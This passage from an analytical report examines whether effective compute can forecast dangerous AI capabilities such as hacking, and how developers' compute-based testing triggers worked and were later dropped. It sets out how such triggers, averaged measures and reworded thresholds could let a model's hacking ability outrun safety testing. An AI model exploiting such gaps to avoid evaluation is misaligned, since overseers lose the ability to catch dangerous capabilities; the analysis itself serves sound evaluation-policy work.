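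A weighted sum also assumes that enough tokens can make up for any shortage of training compute. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, scores stopped rising beyond a certain number of tokens, and models trained with more compute did better at every token budget, so extra tokens could replace training compute only over a limited range. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) offers a theoretical reason for such a limit. It treats reasoning as a search through skills the model acquired in training, so how much a longer search helps depends on which skills the model has.

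METR (2026) adds, in a July post on measures of model ability, that the relationship between spending and scores can vary between fields. Scores sometimes rise linearly with the logarithm of spending and sometimes follow a power law, and there may be no consistent pattern. A formula that works for hacking could therefore be wrong for another skill, even with different weights.

A model's training compute is fixed once training ends, but each user chooses how many tokens to spend, so the same model would have a different combined figure for someone who spends $10 on a run and someone who spends $1,000. Costs also change over time. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a broad index of benchmarks falls about 73-fold a year, though a different averaging method that leaves out one extreme case gives 27-fold. A result that is too expensive for most attackers when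 a model comes out could be affordable a year later.

### Do the strongest models gain the most?

A defender of effective compute could reply that tools and longer runs mostly amplify what training has already produced. If the best-trained models also gain the most from them, effective compute would still rank models correctly, even if it understated the differences between them.

There is good evidence that larger and newer models gain more from these additions. Davidson and colleagues found that step-by-step prompting usually helped larger models more, and that small versions of Toolformer had difficulty learning to use their tools. Ruiloba Portilla compared two open models that OpenAI released on the same day, the larger of which had nine times as much training compute. On a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from each extra token. In AISI's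 data, the trend is steeper at 50 million tokens, so newer models also gained more from the larger budget. A weighted sum of logarithms cannot reproduce that result, because it predicts that a 20-fold increase in budget multiplies every model's horizon by the same amount. It would need an extra term for the interaction between training and run-time compute.

The pattern has exceptions. On another of Ruiloba Portilla's tests, the smaller model gained more per token. McFadyen and colleagues found that dividing a budget among ten attempts helped newer models less than older ones on all five of their tests, probably in part because the newer models already solved more tasks in one attempt. On FrontierMath, the three newest models did slightly worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

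That result favours long runs for strong models, but long runs may have a limit too. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) gave agents 100 million tokens for each of fourteen open-ended problems, including machine-learning research. The agents improved quickly at first but eventually fell behind what independent attempts would have achieved with the same number of tokens. This may be because an agent that has spent hours on one approach tends to continue with it, while a new attempt can start with a different idea.

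Even if stronger models usually gain more from these methods, they stay ahead only when every model gets similar help. In one of Davidson and colleagues' examples, GPT-3.5 in an elaborate scaffold beat GPT-4 with ordinary prompting on a programming test, although GPT-4 was trained with about ten times as much compute. The scaffold used about 80 times as much compute per answer. GPT-4 might well have regained its lead in the same scaffold, but testing GPT-3.5 with ordinary prompting would still not have shown what someone could do with it.

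## Can dangerous capabilities be forecast from effective compute?

A developer that wants safeguards ready when it finishes a model has to estimate the model's dangerous abilities months earlier. At that point it knows roughly how much compute the training run will use and how good its methods are, but it can't test the model yet. If every ability rose smoothly with effective compute, the developer could test a few smaller models and extrapolate. Since 2022, researchers have argued about whether some abilities appear too suddenly to be forecast this way.

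### Abilities that seem to appear from nowhere

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. In its charts, performance stays near chance while training compute grows by several powers of ten, then rises well above chance. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers, until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, models trained with about 10²² FLOP did no better than guessing, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as much compute did far better.

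A failure at one scale is weak evidence that larger models will fail too. GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause, but Google's PaLM later beat chance with about eight times as much compute and without the design changes they had suggested.

Even a real jump in ability need not come at the same training compute in the next model. In one study, training models to follow instructions worsened the performance of those trained with 7 × 10²¹ FLOP or less and helped only at around 10²³ FLOP, but other researchers soon got it to work in smaller models of a different design.

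Wei and colleagues suggested that grading methods might explain the apparent jumps. If an answer counts only when every character is right, a model can get steadily closer to the right answer while still scoring zero. On six tasks with apparent jumps, they found that the loss on the correct answer improved even among small models whose scores had not moved. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) developed this objection in a paper that asked whether emergent abilities were a mirage. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) summarise it in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, writing that apparent jumps depend heavily on how testers grade answers and that progress that looks sudden on one measure can look smooth on another.

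*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) offers a further explanation, which is that earlier charts often had only about five models spread over many powers of ten in compute. With so few points, even a smooth S-curve can look like a step.

These explanations probably account for many of the jumps, but grading cannot account for all of them. Wei and colleagues also found jumps on classification tasks, where a model chooses from a few options and partial credit does not apply. Although loss fell smoothly, they could not use it to predict the scale at which a score would jump. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, still has a section on whether emergent abilities really exist.

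### A chain of 32 steps

The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack, has 32 steps. Suppose a model has the same chance p of succeeding at each step, the steps are independent, and one failure ends the attack. Its chance of finishing is then p³².

| Success at each step | Average steps completed | Success at the whole attack |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.7 | 3% |
| 97% | 20.1 | 38% |
| 99% | 27.2 | 72% |

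A rise of nine percentage points in reliability turns an attack that almost always fails into one that usually works.

Suppose that the failure rate per step falls smoothly with effective compute, halving with each fourfold increase. If it starts at 20% and falls to 10%, 5%, 2.5% and 1.25%, success at the whole attack rises from 0.1% to 3%, 19%, 44% and 67%. A tester who makes ten attempts with the second model has a 71% chance of seeing no successes, and would then have nothing to extrapolate from, even though the model two fourfold increases later succeeds almost half the time.

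Schaeffer and colleagues' point applies fully to this example, since a chart of success per step would show gradual progress. But the attacker wants the database at the end of the chain, and completing 31 steps may be worth nothing to him. The all-or-nothing score therefore measures the harm better than success per step does, even if it is worse at tracking the model's progress. The danger arrives earlier if the attacker can retry. With about a 3% chance per attempt, an attacker who can try 100 times has about a 97% chance of at least one success, as long as the attempts are independent and nobody stops him.

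Forecasters can still use the objection by extrapolating the success rate per step and then calculating the chance of completing the chain. However, this calculation magnifies small errors. If a forecaster expects 97% reliability per step and the model achieves 98%, the attack succeeds 52% of the time instead of the forecast 38%.

Real attacks are also less regular than this. Agents can retry a failed step, and one step may be much harder than the rest. In that case, the whole attack depends on a single skill, which may not improve smoothly.

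### From compute to loss to a test score

The most direct forecasting method has two stages. A scaling law converts the planned compute into an expected loss, and an S-shaped curve, fitted to earlier models, converts that loss into a benchmark score. The first stage is reliable when training methods stay the same. In the second stage, a steady fall in loss can produce a sudden rise in the score.

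Pimpale and colleagues tested a version of this method. Many developers train small models on more text than would make the best use of training compute, because small models are cheaper to run. To compare such models fairly, the researchers calculated each model's loss from its size and the amount of text it was trained on, then found the smallest amount of compute that could have reached the same loss. They fitted an S-curve to predict scores from this adjusted compute.

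The test used 38 models and six benchmarks of instruction following, mathematics, science, general knowledge and reasoning, none of which measures a hazardous skill directly. Pimpale and colleagues sorted the models by release date into four groups, then predicted each group after the first by fitting the curve to all the earlier ones. They counted errors only for frontier models, because those might bring new dangers. The typical error was 11.9 percentage points.

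Average performance over many tasks seems easier to predict than performance on a single task. Pimpale and colleagues cite David Owen's 2024 finding that compute predicts total performance on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, but not performance on the individual tasks. This is a problem for safety work, which often needs a forecast for one particular task.

The adjusted compute also counts only pre-training. It corrects for an inefficient split between model size and the amount of training text, but it leaves out gains from better methods and reasoning training, so this was not a test of effective compute.

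### Passing through a few general abilities

Ruan and colleagues put a small set of general abilities between compute and the target test. Each model has a short list of ability scores, S, and two equations connect them to the rest:

S = θ × log C + ν

log-odds of success = β · S + α

C is training compute. The values θ and ν describe how efficiently a given model family, such as Llama 2, turns compute into ability. The values β and α depend on the target test and are the same for every family. The log-odds of a success rate s are ln(s / (1 − s)), so the second equation also describes an S-curve.

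The researchers extracted S by applying principal component analysis to the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on ordinary benchmarks. Three components explained about 97% of the variance. Within a family, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute (R² above 0.9).

Ruan and colleagues then fitted the equations to the 47 models trained with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2 and predicted the performance of the 30 larger ones. They tested the method on tasks including four that Wei and colleagues had called emergent: unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, and two arithmetic tasks. The method often predicted where performance would rise sharply using only models that scored slightly above chance, and its errors were much smaller than those of forecasts from training compute alone. For the arithmetic tasks, they had to lower the compute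 limit to a quarter of its original value because too many of the small models already had nearly perfect scores.

Ruan and colleagues also published their fitted curves in May 2024 and compared them that September with 20 new models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The predictions for the emergent tasks held up well, but a forecast for school mathematics with plain prompting was somewhat off. This test is stronger than most in the field because nobody could have adjusted the curves to fit the new results.

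"Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" used ordinary benchmark scores to predict how well agents would do on two collections of general tasks, AgentBench and AgentBoard. Programming ability weighed heavily in both forecasts, which fits the close link between hacking and software skill. The forecast for GPT-4 was accurate, but the evidence is thin, because the held-out models were only GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one collection and GPT-4 on the other, and neither collection tested dangerous skills.

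To forecast from compute with this method, a forecaster needs θ and ν for the new family, which requires testing at least some of its models first. A developer with several small models in the same family can do this, but an outsider usually has to wait for the release. Because GPT-4's training compute was secret, Ruan and colleagues predicted its performance as an agent from its scores on other tests. They later revised the paper to stress that its forecasts start from benchmark scores.

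The equations also give a version of effective compute: the compute a Llama 2 model would need to match a given model. Because β differs between tests, the same model can have different Llama 2 equivalents for coding and for Persian. Forecasting performance on a hazardous task requires that task's own β, and estimating it requires results from models that can already do some of the task.

Kearns also argues that the components overfit the benchmarks used to extract them. His own model, which separates size from ability and allows for measurement error, predicted performance on held-out tasks more accurately.

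### Forecasting agents by date

Pimpale and colleagues compared forecasts from compute with forecasts from an even simpler input, the release date. They used each input to forecast directly, then through the first principal component, and then through a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers. The table gives the typical error for frontier models, in percentage points.

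| Middle step | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Chatbot Arena rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| First principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

When the forecast included a middle step, release date predicted better than compute. This makes sense for frontier models, because compute and methods both improve over time, which makes release date a better proxy for effective compute than pre-training compute is. The comparison rests on few frontier models and on test periods as short as two months. Release date also can't distinguish the more dangerous of two models released in the same month. When Pimpale and colleagues predicted all models instead of just the frontier, compute did better, with a typical error of 10.2 points compared with 14.6 for release date.

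Pimpale and colleagues used the date and the Chatbot Arena rating to forecast performance on three agent benchmarks. Cybench, which uses tasks from professional hacking competitions, is a clear test of hazardous skill. The other two are SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems scored so that human experts get 1. The researchers ran 17 models on Cybench and SWE-bench Verified in a simple scaffold, and they made separate forecasts for that scaffold and for the best public ones.

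Forecasts can also use the Epoch Capabilities Index as a middle step. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained 0.55 units a year on the scale in their paper (95% interval: 0.45 to 0.67), and that each additional unit multiplied METR's time horizon by about 40. Together, these figures imply that the time horizon grows 7.6-fold a year. The fitted line predicted the time horizons of held-out models well, but Ho and colleagues had picked those models at random, so the line was fitted partly to models newer than some of those it predicted. This is easier than predicting the time horizons of future models.

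Results from 2026 allow a better test. GPT-5 had a horizon of 214 minutes in August 2025. If horizons grew 7.6-fold a year, the best models should have reached about 10 hours in February 2026 and 14 hours in April. METR measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in April.

Part of the shortfall may come from METR's change of task suite in January. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared seven models measured on both versions and found that a doubling on the old suite corresponded to a factor of about 2.3 on the new one. That correction raises the February forecast to about 12 hours. The close match is partly luck, since seven models give only a rough correction, but general capability was clearly a good predictor of the time horizon six months ahead.

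The uncertainty becomes very large over three years. Ho and colleagues forecast a horizon of 17 weeks for October 2028, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. The fastest yearly gain in their interval is about 1.5 times the slowest, but the horizon grows exponentially, so the two ends of the interval differ by a factor of almost 12.

### How the forecasts turned out

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports the results of a survey in which 421 people forecast AI performance on several benchmarks at the end of 2025. AI Digest, a website about AI progress, ran the survey. Most respondents came through social media and a newsletter. Some were well-known forecasters, but the group was not an expert panel, and half expected machines to outperform workers at every task by 2030.

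The table compares the survey's median forecasts with Pimpale and colleagues' forecasts for January 2026. Their SWE-bench and Cybench figures assume the best scaffolds.

| Test | Score at the start | Survey median | Pimpale and colleagues | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 66% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55–72% | 88% | 87% | 81% |
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 0.73 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | – | 73% |
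| FrontierMath | 2–24% | 40% | – | 41% |

The second column gives ranges because the announcement of OpenAI's o3 raised the best known scores while the survey was open. The RE-Bench result covers only five of the benchmark's seven problems.

The survey and the statistical model both had their largest errors, in percentage points, on Cybench, the one benchmark that tests hacking, and both forecasts were too low. On Pimpale and colleagues' curve, Cybench scores reach 66% in January 2026 and 90% around December, which implies 82% in about July. The actual score of 82% came about six months earlier than that. Six months is at least one full testing interval for a company that tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute.

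Epoch AI read explanations from a few dozen respondents and found two likely reasons for the Cybench error. Some respondents had not extended the existing trend, and many thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny. The second mistake is about what companies disclose, so it isn't evidence that hacking ability is hard to predict.

Pimpale and colleagues based their forecasts on models that had improved mainly through pre-training, and they warned that reasoning models might make the forecasts too cautious. They expected RE-Bench scores to reach 1 around December 2026, with an interval from August 2025 to May 2033. The result fell inside that interval, but a range of almost eight years is of little use for planning.

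The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings during 2025. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a rise from Low to Medium in cybersecurity, 65% for the same rise in autonomy, and 30% for a rise from Medium to High for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three rises happened. The forecasts' Brier score (the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome) was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 earned by answering 50% each time. Three questions are far too few to judge forecasters by, and events with a 30% chance often happen.

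Epoch AI thinks respondents underestimated how much models could help non-experts in biology, and notes that superforecasters and biology experts had made a similar mistake in another study. But the survey question depended on OpenAI's rating, and mid-2025 models gave novices no clear advantage in the laboratory trial. Forecasters may therefore have misjudged the rating more than they misjudged how much the models help.

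Forecasts of time horizons are hard to score even after the fact. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* checks forecasts by the group that wrote AI 2027, a scenario of very fast AI progress. METR's 80% horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the group's April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the trajectory the group had published. The two ratios differ because the published graph contained an error.

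Cyber forecasts did not become reliable in 2026 either, when AISI kept raising its own and progress still exceeded them.

### Three sources of error

To see why forecasts go wrong, it helps to write a model's result on skill i as a sum:

log-odds of success = aᵢ × G + rᵢ + eᵢ

G is the model's general level, aᵢ is how strongly the skill depends on G, and rᵢ is the model's residual on that skill. The last term, eᵢ, is elicitation, or how much of the skill the testers bring out with their scaffold, prompts and token budget. A forecaster can be wrong about any of the three terms.

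An error in G pushes the forecasts for all skills in the same direction, but the forecast errors for 2025 went in different directions. Measured in log-odds, Cybench improved nearly twice as much as the survey's median respondent expected, while SWE-bench, counting from o3's score, improved about half as much as expected. FrontierMath was almost exactly as expected. Respondents therefore seem to have judged general progress fairly well but misjudged how it would be spread across skills.

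Individual forecasters' results were similarly uneven. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, staff members who outperformed most other forecasters did particularly well on Cybench, where progress was faster than the group expected. They did worst on SWE-bench or RE-Bench, where they expected too much progress. Predicting fast progress everywhere will therefore be accurate for only some skills.

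Pimpale and colleagues ran backtests that can be used to estimate how much the residual matters. When they predicted a new model's benchmark scores from its known first principal component, the typical error was 6.8 points. When they also had to predict the component from the release date, the typical error was 8.2 points. About 70% of the squared error therefore remained when the general level was known. This estimate is rough because the 6.8 figure covers all models and the 8.2 figure covers only frontier models. It also applies to forecasts a few months ahead, and uncertainty about the general level grows with each additional year.

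A constant residual causes little forecasting error, because a forecaster can measure it once and include it in the next forecast. Forecasts go wrong when the residual changes, as it perhaps did with Mythos Preview in April 2026, and forecasters cannot predict such changes from effective compute.

Better elicitation can raise a model's score as much as almost two years of progress would. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed about 33% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified with Pimpale and colleagues' simple scaffold and 62% with the best public one. They forecast a score of 90% around March 2026 with the best scaffolds and in January 2028 with the simple one, 22 months later. For Cybench the difference was only six months, which they attribute to how little work had gone into elicitation on it. Part of the Cybench surprise may therefore have come from elicitation improving as it already had in software engineering,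 but published scores are not enough to distinguish this from a change in the models.

*The Capability Frontier* (2026) provides evidence that the problem is general. It compared 21 language models on 16 benchmarks and found that results from one model and one attempt can greatly understate what people could achieve with existing models and budgets. Its estimate of what they could achieve is an upper limit, because getting close to it requires a good way to choose which model or answer to use.

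### Directions, dates and missing data

On this evidence, forecasters can predict that a dangerous skill will improve as general capability rises, and roughly how high scores on the average benchmark will be a year ahead. They cannot yet predict when a particular model will cross a given threshold. Pimpale and colleagues' best guess was that models would reach 90% on Cybench in December 2026, with an interval from April 2026 to April 2029 that did not account for possible changes in how developers train models. A company could reasonably use such a forecast to decide when to start building safeguards, but using it to justify not testing a finished model would be reckless.

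Much of the data needed for better forecasts is missing from the public record. Costa examined 62 AI systems and found only seven with both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. All 35 open-weight systems had compute estimates, but none had a time horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 19 had no compute estimate, including every closed model from 2026. Costa chose the systems himself, so the exact shares mean little, but the figures are clearly not missing at random. The companies with the most capable models keep their training compute secret, so a curve fitted to the other systems could be wrong for the most capable ones.

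Seven systems are too few to separate the effect of compute from the effects of better methods, longer runs or the passage of time. Publishing training compute for closed models would help, and so would running the same long agent tasks on open models whose compute is already known.

Forecasts also need tests that stay comparable. When an organisation replaces an old test with a harder one, it has to run many of the same models on both to learn how the two scales relate. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% difference in slope would take about 23 to 31 shared models, if their scores were spread like those of the six or seven models in existing comparisons. Choosing models that cover the full range of scores could reduce that number. Independent measurements are also scarce, with 73% of the results in Costa's collection coming from METR's task suite.

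Testers could reduce the elicitation error by running each model at several token budgets and in more than one scaffold, then publishing all the results. Forecasters could then see whether a higher score came from a better model or a better set-up. Cyber ranges would be more useful for forecasting if testers always reported the success rate at each step, since these rates can start to rise well before the first complete attack.

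Faster detection could make up for some of the weakness in forecasting. In simulations, Epoch AI could reliably detect a doubling in the speed of general progress within two to three months. By then, models would have made progress that would have taken four to six months at the old rate. The simulations assumed a single, clean change of speed. A rise in hacking ability alone might barely change an index of general capabilities.

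Developers can make these forecasts much more easily than outsiders. They know how much compute they use, can test small models from the same family, and can save copies of a large model during training. A developer could test hacking on those early copies at several budgets, write down a forecast for the finished model, and publish the forecast with the result. Ruan and colleagues did something similar for word puzzles and arithmetic in 2024. Doing this with a cyber range would directly test whether effective compute predicts a dangerous skill closely enough to schedule safety tests by it.

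## How have developers used effective compute to decide when to test for danger?

In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each adopted a plan to check its models for dangerous capabilities whenever effective compute had grown by a set factor. By mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had removed that factor from their main safety policies.

### The original rules

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) required the company to test after every 4-fold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. Suppose a new run uses ten times as much compute as the last tested model, with the same methods. It passes the 4-fold mark 40% of the way through, so Anthropic would have had to test the unfinished model. The company also promised to test every three months, to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools.

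OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set a shorter interval, calling for tests whenever effective compute had more than doubled, or after a "major algorithmic breakthrough". OpenAI did not define effective compute. It recognised that capabilities in different fields might not improve at the same rate, so it planned to act when any one category of risk rose, without waiting for the others. In one of its worked examples, a better prompting technique leads OpenAI to forecast that a model still in training will reach the highest level of cyber risk within six months.

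Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 had the longest interval. The company aimed to test after every 6-fold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

How long these intervals last depends on how fast effective compute grows. The estimate used so far is 15-fold a year. Anthropic's rough estimate for 2018 to 2024 was 35-fold a year, which it got by multiplying 4.2 for compute, 2.8 for algorithms and an informal estimate of 3 for work after pre-training.

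| Increase that triggers tests | Interval at 15-fold growth a year | Interval at 35-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold (OpenAI) | 3.1 months | 2.3 months |
| 4-fold (Anthropic) | 6.1 months | 4.7 months |
| 6-fold (Google DeepMind) | 7.9 months | 6.0 months |

Anthropic also wanted its tests to give a warning before a model became dangerous. It aimed to set the warning threshold at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. In the worst case, a model falls just short of the threshold in one round of tests, and effective compute then grows 4-fold before the next round. That leaves a factor of 1.5 before the model becomes dangerous, so Anthropic could continue training while it ran the tests.

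### What Anthropic counted as effective compute

Anthropic's 2023 definition of effective compute covered improvements in both pre-training and fine-tuning, but its example measure was the loss on a set of test text, which mostly reflects pre-training. Reasoning training could make a model much better at hacking while hardly changing how well it predicts ordinary text. In that case, only the tests run every three months would catch the improvement.

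Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) tied effective compute more closely to dangerous capabilities by measuring it on automated tests "in risk-relevant domains". The company now compared each model with the last one that had gone through a full assessment. The policy required a new full assessment if the model had gained 4-fold or more in effective compute on those tests, or if there had been six months of improvements in fine-tuning and other methods of drawing out a model's abilities. The officer in charge of the policy could also order one. Otherwise, no further testing was necessary.

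Testing in risk-relevant fields is better than relying on general loss, but averaging across fields could still hide a jump in one of them. Anthropic planned to combine results from several datasets, such as coding and science, into one weighted figure. Suppose it weighted the two fields equally and averaged their gains on a logarithmic scale. If science did not improve, coding could improve almost 16-fold without reaching the fourfold average that triggers an assessment, because the square root of 16 is 4. Anthropic did not publish its weights and called the choice of method an open research question.

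The company planned to track effective compute during pre-training. It had no good way to measure gains from later work, so it used calendar time for that stage. It estimated that work after pre-training was equivalent to multiplying effective compute by 3 each year, or by 1.7 in six months. But OpenAI had announced o1-preview a month before the policy took effect, and rough estimates of the gain from o1's reasoning training ranged from a factor of 3 for recalling facts to several hundred for fixing bugs.

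Anthropic extended the time between testing rounds from three months to six because frequent testing had left its teams too little time to improve the tests. It also dropped the 6-fold buffer, reasoning that nobody could yet say with confidence how large a buffer should be.

### Claude 3.5 Sonnet

In June 2024, Anthropic's new Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64% of the problems in an internal coding test, up from 38% for Claude 3 Opus, the company's strongest model until then. Each problem required the model to understand an open-source program and then fix a bug or add a feature from a written description. Despite this improvement, Anthropic announced that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached the 4-fold increase in effective compute that would trigger its full set of safety tests.

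The model's ratio of successes to failures almost tripled, from 0.6 to 1.8. Increasing the ratio by the same factor again would take the score to 84%. Programming is closely related to hacking and long autonomous work, so a safety tester would want to know about a change this large.

Scores on this test may rise very steeply with effective compute. That would be compatible with the one-number hypothesis, but a 4-fold interval would then be too wide for this skill. Another explanation is that Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved more at programming than in general, so a general measure of effective compute would have been the wrong measure to use for this skill. Anthropic doesn't seem to have published a forecast of the programming score, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right. Critics suggested at the time that the company should make such forecasts and reconsider its threshold whenever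 a model clearly exceeded them.

The 4-fold rule determined when Anthropic had to run the full set of tests, but the company could run lighter ones at any time. The three-month rule would also have required a round of tests at about the same time, because Claude 3 Opus had come out in March.

The case also raises the question of how to count models that are small for the amount of text they are trained on. By the 6ND formula, a model with a third of an older model's parameters and nine times its training text uses three times as much compute, but it performs about as well. A company that multiplies physical compute by a factor for better methods would count a 3-fold increase, while one that measures performance would count almost none. If the first company then trained a model with three times the older model's parameters and three times its text, it would use nine times the older model's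 compute but only three times the small model's. If it compared each model only with the one before it, neither step would count as a 4-fold increase. Measuring performance avoids this problem, as does comparing each model with the last one the company fully assessed, which Anthropic did from October 2024.

### When one skill runs ahead

Epoch AI's estimate that Claude Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead of the trend in hacking makes it possible to work out how badly a compute trigger could fail. If effective compute grows by a factor of G each year, a lead of m months is equivalent to

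extra effective compute = G^(m/12)

The table applies this to Epoch AI's central estimate and to both ends of its 90% interval.

| Lead in hacking | At 15-fold growth a year | At 35-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.0-fold | 2.4-fold |
| 7 months | 4.9-fold | 8.0-fold |
| 13 months | 19-fold | 47-fold |

At 15-fold growth, a 7-month lead exceeds the testing intervals of OpenAI and Anthropic, but not that of Google DeepMind. At 35-fold growth, it exceeds all three.

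The lead also comes on top of general progress since the last test. If a model's general effective compute has grown 3.9-fold, just too little to trigger a test, and its hacking is a further 4.9-fold ahead, its effective compute for hacking has grown 19-fold. Under Anthropic's 2023 design, a model that had narrowly avoided the alarm in the previous round would now be far beyond the 6-fold buffer, and nobody would have tested it again. That buffer left room for a lead of only 1.5-fold, which is less than two months of progress at 15-fold growth a year and below even the low end of Epoch AI's interval.

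Testing every three months would have reduced the problem but not solved it. At the slower growth rate, general progress over three months equals about a 2-fold increase in effective compute. Combined with a 4.9-fold lead in hacking, that makes nearly 10-fold, which is still more than the buffer.

These calculations assume that effective compute grows steadily, that hacking had previously kept pace with it, and that the whole lead appeared between two rounds of tests. They also assume that Mythos Preview was ahead only in hacking, which is disputed. If it was ahead in everything, a compute trigger would have prompted tests sooner. The figures describe what could go wrong under such a rule, but Anthropic did test the model's hacking before release.

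### From compute to releases and reports

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was the last version before a complete rewrite in February 2026. The company's changelog shows no change to the 4-fold rule in 2025, so the rule probably lasted until the rewrite. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), as revised in July, mentions the rule only in its record of past versions.

Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all the models the company has released, along with any internal models that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those in earlier reports. Anthropic also promises a separate analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. In 2024, it had defined a similar phrase, "notably more capable", partly by the 4-fold rule. The new phrase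 has no numerical threshold, so the company has to judge which models qualify.

The policy also lists capability thresholds, which call for stronger safeguards when a model has a specified dangerous capability, regardless of its compute. They cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in sensitive positions, and automated research. There is no separate threshold for offensive hacking. In 2024, Anthropic also listed cyber operations only as a capability to keep under review.

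OpenAI dropped its 2-fold rule earlier, in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and did not mention the removal in the accompanying list of changes. It now tests before any release or update that could plausibly reach a capability threshold its existing safeguards don't cover. This includes every frontier model it plans to release, internal agents that substantially advance the frontier, and older models if it decides to let users fine-tune them or download their parameters. OpenAI can also choose to test a model during development if its forecasts suggest a severe risk.

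The new rule better accounts for what fine-tuning can add to a finished model. OpenAI explained that advances in reasoning could produce new capabilities with less training, which allowed more frequent releases. It therefore planned to run automated tests on every covered model and save slower methods, such as laboratory studies and expert red-teaming, for cases that needed a closer look. In the same revision, it stopped tracking persuasion under the framework, arguing that the risks did not fit its definition of severe harm.

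In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate compliance document, OpenAI still follows the compute thresholds set by law, but it notes that the Preparedness Framework does not depend on them.

### From High to Critical in seven months

OpenAI sets two capability thresholds for hacking, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

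OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026. The model was GPT-5.3-Codex, and its system card describes the decision as a precaution. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that Astra might be Critical. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September, about seven months after the first High rating.

With effective compute growing 15-fold a year, a developer that tested at every 4-fold increase would have run one round of tests in those seven months, or two rounds if it tested at every 2-fold increase. That is very little warning for a company that has to design new safeguards between the two levels. But the time between ratings is only a rough measure of progress. OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex High as a precaution, and the model may have been below that threshold. The two levels are also not necessarily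 a fixed distance apart.

OpenAI had expected to have more time to update its framework. In 2025 it wrote that it would do so before any of its models became Critical, or else halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the rewrite was still under way on 18 August, after the evidence about Astra had become public.

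Capability thresholds also have a weakness, because a company can reword them. In 2023, one of OpenAI's two tests for Critical required a model to be able to exploit flaws "across all software projects". Since 2025, being able to exploit them in "many hardened real-world critical systems" has been enough. This change made the threshold easier to reach, but a company under commercial pressure could also make one harder to reach.

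### Using an index to detect acceleration

Anthropic still uses the idea behind effective compute, but for a different purpose, which is to define one of its capability thresholds. That threshold is a dramatic acceleration of AI progress caused by automated research. In 2024 Anthropic defined this as two years of average growth in effective compute, roughly 1,000-fold, happening within one year. Its 2026 policy also refers to doubling the rate of progress, for example from 9-fold a year to 81-fold.

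To look for such an acceleration, Anthropic calculates its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a web page summarising this part of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, explains the method. Anthropic scores about 300 models on hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It plots the scores against time, splits the trend at an earlier model and fits a straight line to each part. The slope ratio is then

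slope ratio = slope after the split / slope before the split

A ratio above 1 means that progress has sped up. If the index rises in a straight line with the logarithm of effective compute, a ratio of 2 squares the yearly growth factor, as in Anthropic's example of 9 and 81. The system card reported three results, to which the last column applies the same calculation:

| Split at | Slope before (points a year) | Slope after | Ratio | What 9-fold growth would become |
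|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 | 81-fold |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 | 60-fold |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 | 12,000-fold |

The last ratio depends mainly on the difference in score between two models released about two months apart, so it is not a credible estimate of lasting growth. At 67.4 points a year, that difference is about 11 points. If the score for Mythos Preview were three points too high, the true ratio would be about 3.1. An error of that size is quite possible, because most of the benchmarks were too easy for the model, which made its score uncertain.

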